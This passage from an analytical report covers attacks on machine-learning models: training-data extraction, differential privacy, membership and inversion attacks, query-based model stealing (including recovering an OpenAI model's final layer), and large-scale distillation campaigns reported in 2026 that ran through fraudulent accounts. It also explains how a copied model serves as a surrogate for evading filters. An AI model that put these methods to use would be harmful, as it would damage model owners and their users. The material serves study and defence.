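Private messages or medical notes would be more valuable to a criminal than text from books, but the book experiments provide little evidence about them. Popular books appear many times on the web, and repetition makes memorisation more likely, while a private message may appear in the training data only once. Much of what models leak when no specific text is targeted is also worthless. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that the matches it inspected from three open models were mostly software licences,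 standard notices, coding exercises and similar material.

An attacker who doesn't already have the text may also be unable to tell memorised text from invented text. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a model may produce hundreds of inexact outputs along with a single exact passage. Even an exact match isn't proof of memorisation, because a model can copy text from its prompt or predict a common phrase. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes counting a match as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than similar text from outside the training data.

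### What differential privacy guarantees

For a trained model, differential privacy limits the influence of one record as follows:

P(w | data with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(w | data without the record)

The same limit must hold with the two datasets swapped. A small ε means training would have been almost as likely to produce the same parameters without the record, so the parameters reveal little about whether the record was in the training data. Methods for training neural networks usually allow a tiny probability, δ, that the limit fails.

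The factor e^ε is the most by which an attacker's odds of membership can rise:

| ε | Largest rise in odds | Suspicion that starts at 50% | Suspicion that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | At most 52.5% | At most 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | At most 73% | At most 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | At most 88% | At most 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | At most 99.97% | At most 96.8% |

An ε of 8 guarantees very little, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit it sets. Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that an ε of 0.01 would be enough to prevent membership inference, but add that there is no agreement on a good value.

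The same factor limits how many members an attack can find at a given false-positive rate. The white-box attack on shopping records found 7.52% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members, a ratio of 75. An ε below 4.3 would rule out that ratio, even for an attacker with the parameters and every other record.

The guarantee weakens when the same information appears in several records. If ε is 2 for one document, it is 20 for a passage that appears in ten documents. Document-level differential privacy would therefore do little to hide a book that is widely quoted on the web. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the whole dataset, so it doesn't protect against property inference.

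### Where the noise enters

In private training, the developer limits and disguises each example's influence while the model learns. Each step uses a batch of B examples:

step direction = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, and C is its maximum allowed length. If C is 1, the program shortens a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. Each example can then change the sum by at most 1, and random noise hides a change of that size. More noise gives a smaller ε but makes learning less accurate. Training also takes more computation because the program has to limit each example's gradient separately.

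The developer could instead train the model normally and add noise to its answers. This takes less computation, but the noise has to be large enough to hide the greatest change that one training record could make to an answer, which is hard to calculate for a neural network. A confidence score could in principle change by as much as 1. With the standard method and an ε of 1, the noise would have an average size of 1, as large as the whole range of scores.

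Each answer also weakens the privacy guarantee. If each answer has an ε of 0.01, the simplest calculation adds these values, giving a total ε of 10 for 1,000 answers. A model trained with differential privacy, however, can answer any number of questions without revealing more than its parameters do.

### Testing the "solvable" verdict

Raff and colleagues describe differential privacy as easy to add to a model's interface and provably secure, with some loss of accuracy. They cite papers from 2008 to 2020 on its use by the US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft. Those projects mainly protected statistics, such as commuting patterns and browser settings, so they aren't evidence that companies can easily protect trained models.

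Google has used differentially private training for the models that suggest the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard. In September 2025 it also released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google found no sign of memorised text when it prompted the model with 50 tokens of training data, but likened its abilities to those of non-private models from about five years earlier.

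The loss of accuracy is smaller when a developer starts from an existing model. Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that a classifier trained privately from scratch reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8, while non-private networks reach about 95%. By fine-tuning a network pretrained on a huge collection of other pictures, they reached 86.7% on ImageNet at the same ε, 4.3 points below the best non-private model of the time. The privacy guarantee covered only the ImageNet pictures, not the earlier collection.

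Raff and colleagues suggest changing the task to reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy. For example, a company could merge rare categories into "other", because unusual records are the hardest to hide. They accept that this may make the model less useful.

These two ways of adding noise reveal a contradiction in the nine-cell table's entries for inversion. The table lists a "low" accuracy loss and training cost for black- and grey-box attackers, but an infinite training cost for white-box attackers. Adding noise to answers fits the low training cost but gives no protection once an attacker has the parameters. Private training's guarantee still holds if the parameters leak, so the cost of defending against a white-box attacker is not infinite. However, private training has the same accuracy loss and training cost for all three attackers, and these are often higher than "low".

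A company may be able to rely on protecting its model's answers if it keeps the model on its own servers and limits queries. It can't rely on this if it publishes the model's parameters, and the table's near-zero attack rate for white-box inversion is then hard to justify.

### Inversion at the three levels compared

The success rates below come from different tests and measure different things. The face-reconstruction rates are based on Gemini's judgements. Some attacks listed as black-box also need data similar to the training data, which would be grey-box knowledge under stricter definitions.

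| Attacker and goal | Success | Resources | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, face reconstruction | 70–80% on one network | The parameters and similar public photographs | Low unless the person's face is hard to find |
| White-box, membership | 0.5–7.5% of members, with one false accusation per 1,000 non-members | The parameters, training settings and all other training records | Low for attackers, but useful for audits |
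| White-box, property of the dataset | 95–96% for gender and race | The parameters, similar data and 1,000 surrogates | Moderate if the data belongs to a competitor |
| White-box, memorised text | About 96% of one famous book, under 2% of most books | A downloaded model and GPU time | Low for published books, uncertain for private text |
| Grey-box, membership from scores | 0.6–1.0% of members at the same rate of false accusations | Scores, similar data and 127 reference models | Low unless membership itself reveals something harmful |
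| Grey-box, memorised text through fine-tuning | Roughly 3% of the average book in stretches of over 50 words, up to 69% | Paid fine-tuning and 100 outputs per excerpt | Mainly useful as evidence in copyright cases |
| Black-box, face reconstruction from labels | 73% on the same network | Similar photographs and $10–60 of queries per person | Low, for the same reason as with the parameters |
| Black-box, property of the dataset, with poisoning | 97–100% | 3–10% of the training data, similar data and about 1,000 queries | Moderate if the attacker already contributes data |
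| Black-box, memorised text | 4–96% of one famous book, 10% or less in most other runs | From $0.16 to about $135 per book, plus any attempts to get past refusals | Low for pirates, higher for copyright owners |

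## Copying a model through its answers

An attacker may want to copy the model itself rather than recover its training data. The most complete copy has the same parameters as the original. A looser copy has different parameters but gives the same answers, right or wrong, on nearly every input. The loosest kind of copy gains some of the original's abilities, such as writing code, without matching its answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and developers often do it legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model.

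*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) uses "fidelity" for matching the original model's answers and "accuracy" for matching its performance. The two aims can conflict. If a spam filter wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate email, a faithful copy has to block the same emails, but a thief who just wants a good filter would prefer a copy that lets them through.

### Solving for the parameters

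Logistic regression, a common kind of classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the features and β is a constant. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse the last step:

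w·x + β = ln(P / (1 − P))

Each query therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, provided that no equation follows from the others.

The toy spam filter from the first section has two features, "prize" (weight 2) and "meeting" (weight −1.5), and blocks anything that scores above 1. Suppose that it also returned a probability based on how far the score was above or below 1:

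| Test email | Probability of spam | ln(P / (1 − P)) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 26.9% | −1 |
| One "prize" | 73.1% | 1 |
| One "meeting" | 7.6% | −2.5 |

An empty email returns the constant, −1. Adding the word "prize" once raises the total by 2, and adding "meeting" once lowers it by 1.5, so three queries reveal the whole filter.

Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. The number of queries depends on the model's features, not on the amount of training data.

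Neural networks are harder to copy because the equations are no longer linear. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, those queries would cost about $6. When the service returned only labels, copying took up to 100 times as many queries, which would cost up to $560. The researchers also made exact copies of models on Amazon's and BigML's services, though they had trained those models themselves.

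A grey-box attacker has fewer unknown parameters to recover. Carlini and colleagues describe earlier work on models that combine a public encoder with a private final layer. The attacker can run the encoder independently and treat its output as the features of a logistic regression. If the encoder produces 2,048 features and the model chooses between two categories, 2,049 queries would be enough, or about $2 at $1 per 1,000 queries. Nearly half of the practitioners in the 2023 survey fine-tuned someone else's model, but the method fails if fine-tuning also changed the encoder. Rounded scores also make the method less exact.

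### One layer of a commercial language model

Exact copying has not worked on whole commercial language models. They have far more parameters and more complicated parts than the networks in those experiments, and an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount to see how the answer changes. Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer of models that OpenAI was selling in January 2024.

That layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same h patterns, and h is much smaller than the vocabulary. Once the attacker has collected more than h lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can work out h from the point at which this starts, and the layer from the patterns, except for a linear transformation that can't be determined. OpenAI did not return full lists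 of scores, but the researchers could reconstruct them using settings it offered to developers.

| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed that the values of h were right. Copying ada's layer took up to 20 million queries, which would have cost $20,000 at $1 per 1,000 queries. It cost $4 because OpenAI charged by the token rather than by the query.

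After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers saw no immediate use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. Someone who wants a large language model's capabilities but can't get its parameters therefore has to distil the model.

### What distillation transfers

In its simplest form, the copier sends prompts to the original, saves the answers and trains another model to produce them:

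minimise −Σ log P_copy(tₖ | prompt, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

Here tₖ is the k-th token of the original's answer. This is ordinary language-model training, except that another model wrote the text. The copier doesn't need to know the original's scores or architecture.

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gives results for smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The models were tested on mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

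| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the original) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest copy kept most of the original's ability on all three tests. The smallest did well on MATH but scored almost two thirds lower than the original on AIME, so a copy tested on only one benchmark can look much better than it is.

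### The case that theft is pointless

Raff and colleagues call model stealing unrealistic in their text, although the nine-cell table groups it with other inversion attacks as "solvable". They argue that a thief would find it easier to build a model than to steal one. Stealing takes time and money, and the copy can be no better than the original, so the thief always stays behind. Their example is OpenAI's GPT model, which Microsoft licensed for $1 billion. A year later, open-source developers had reproduced much of its capability and given it away. A thief also risks legal trouble that an honest competitor avoids.

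The limit on quality applies only to a faithful copy of one model. A company that distils can learn from several models and add its own training, so it could in principle surpass any of them. A company can also use stolen answers to build its own model more cheaply, contrary to the argument's assumption that stealing and building are alternatives. In 2026, US companies and agencies accused several Chinese developers of using stolen answers in this way.

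### The campaigns reported in 2026

The first detailed accusation came in February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. It reported that three Chinese companies had got access anyway, through the 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier, and it broke down their 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
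|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Resellers supplied much of the access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

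Google has also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say that it greatly shortened development and lowered spending, though they give no figure for either saving in their summary. The companies also cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

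On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt in July to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that it withholds from users. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. A limit on queries per account would hardly have affected an operation that sent so few prompts from each one.

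### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic says it identified the companies by matching internet addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but isn't sure that all the activity is connected. CyberScoop found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's statement, and OpenAI declined to give more detail "for security reasons".

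The agencies' advisory says that, to train R1 and V3, DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Neither was available by mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 at the start of that year. The agencies may have had later updates of V3 in mind, but the list can't be right for R1. The wider accusation may still be true, but readers can't rely on the advisory's details.

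None of the three companies that Anthropic named had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese government responded to the agencies' advisory the day after it was issued. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the US of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

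Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers whose products run on Chinese open models. But the publishers of those models chose to release them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit the distillation they say happened. Both sides accept that distillation is a normal technique, so the dispute is mainly about permission and the use of false accounts.

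### How much distillation contributes

Independent estimates are rough. Epoch AI's essay calls the evidence "patchy" and concludes that distillation could let a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. Distillation probably can't make up for the roughly tenfold disadvantage that Chinese companies face. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

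Epoch AI's essay puts the text needed to distil R1 at about 4 billion tokens and estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. At the same rate, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.2 billion. These totals cover only the accounts that Anthropic found and leave out other suppliers' models. Still, they are consistent with the judgement in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a "negligible impact" on its next model, while the other two companies' use was much broader. The agencies' description of distillation as the core of DeepSeek's strategy is hard to reconcile with the small number of exchanges Anthropic counted, unless DeepSeek took far more from other companies.

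*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly give a model an inexpensive starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning. This would limit what copied answers can do, but the campaigns apparently did more than copy answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses for reinforcement learning, and that distillers also use Claude to generate reinforcement learning tasks.

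The newsletter Interconnect argues that cutting off distillation would hurt independent Chinese developers more than those inside large technology groups, which can train on data from their own users. Spending figures are inconclusive about how much companies depend on distillation. Companies that learn from others should need fewer experiments of their own, but Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fits this pattern and Z.AI's does not.

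tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call distillation's influence "plausibly significant". They list it beside smuggled chips, espionage and other American contributions to Chinese models, which makes its separate effect difficult to measure.

### Profiting without catching up

The evidence supports Raff and colleagues on one point. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, seven on average. Distillation may have shortened that gap, but it hasn't put a Chinese company ahead on this measure.

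A copier can still make money without having the best model, because many customers don't need the best one and a developer that spent less on training can charge less. Chan reports that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are gaining American users, some of whom see them as cheaper and more efficient.

Suppose that a company would need $30 million of computing to match a seven-month-old model, and that distillation cuts this to $10 million. If the answers cost $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens cost $1 million, and 24,000 accounts at $1 each add $24,000. The company saves about $19 million. These prices are invented, but the company would still save money if the answers and accounts cost much more. The main penalty that Anthropic and OpenAI describe is the loss of accounts, which the operators could replace.

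But a company that doesn't already train large models would need the same data, plus the staff and computers to use it, and could instead download an open-weight model for free. For most companies, Raff and colleagues are therefore right that stealing a language model makes little sense.

Small models, by contrast, are so cheap to copy that an attacker could do it just to avoid query fees. On a service that charges 50 cents per 1,000 queries, someone who expects to make a million queries would pay $500. Copying a logistic regression first would cost them less than ten cents, and they could then run the remaining queries on the copy for free.

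No defence justifies calling model theft "solvable". Raff and colleagues suggest that differential privacy can slow it down, but accept that this is not a complete solution. The agencies recommend looking for unusual accounts, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers would also harm legitimate customers suspected by mistake. A developer could keep its best model private, but would then lose the income from selling it.

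### Using the copy to attack the original

An attacker can also copy a model to prepare for another attack. An exact copy of a logistic regression gives a black-box attacker white-box knowledge of the model. An approximate copy gives the attacker grey-box knowledge, because it can serve as a surrogate for developing evasion attacks that may transfer to the target. Researchers used this method to beat Proofpoint's email filter.

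Copying the model also reduces the attacker's risk of detection. In the earlier example, a label-only evasion attack cost about $25 per image because the service closed accounts that sent too many harmful pictures. An attacker making a copy can send the service harmless inputs and test harmful ones on the copy. This works only if the copy is also accurate on harmful inputs, which is easier to achieve with a simple model than with a neural network.

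Copying a model can also help with reconstruction. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the simplest of the face-recognition models that Fredrikson and colleagues had attacked, then reconstructed all 40 people's faces from the copy. They calculated that attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. For a single face, the direct attack needs only about 20,600 queries, roughly half as many as copying the model.

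Distilled language models may be less useful as surrogates, since a model can learn to write code like the original without acquiring the same weaknesses. The agencies say that Alibaba improved its Qwen models through distillation, including from Claude. In the prompt-injection competition, none of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL also worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This is only weak evidence, because nobody has established whether Qwen3 VL was distilled from Claude.

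A thief who gets the parameters doesn't need to query the owner's service, and saves the whole cost of training rather than part of it. If the model cost millions to train, the parameters are worth far more to the thief than to an attacker who only wants to fool the model once. The owner has to rely on ordinary security to keep the files from leaking.

### What copying costs and earns

The success rates for small models come from tests in 2016, and the estimate for distillation is much less certain.

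| Attacker and goal | Success | Resources | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, whole model | Complete | A break-in or a leaked file, and hardware to run the model | Very high if the model was expensive to train |
| Grey-box, private final layer on a public encoder | Exact if the encoder is unchanged and the scores are precise | About 2,049 queries, or $2, for 2,048 features | Moderate, mainly as preparation for evasion |
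| Black-box, logistic regression | Exact, given precise probabilities | 41 queries on average, under ten cents | Good for heavy users of a paid service and for evasion |
| Black-box, small neural network | Over 99.9% agreement | 11,125 queries, or $6, and up to 100 times as many with labels only | Good if the model is valuable or guards something valuable |
| Black-box, one layer of a language model | Worked on two OpenAI models before the 2024 fixes | $4–12 | Almost none |
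| Black-box, distillation of a leading language model | Some abilities, perhaps with several times less computing | Up to millions of exchanges, thousands of accounts and the means to train a large model | High for an established developer, low for most others |
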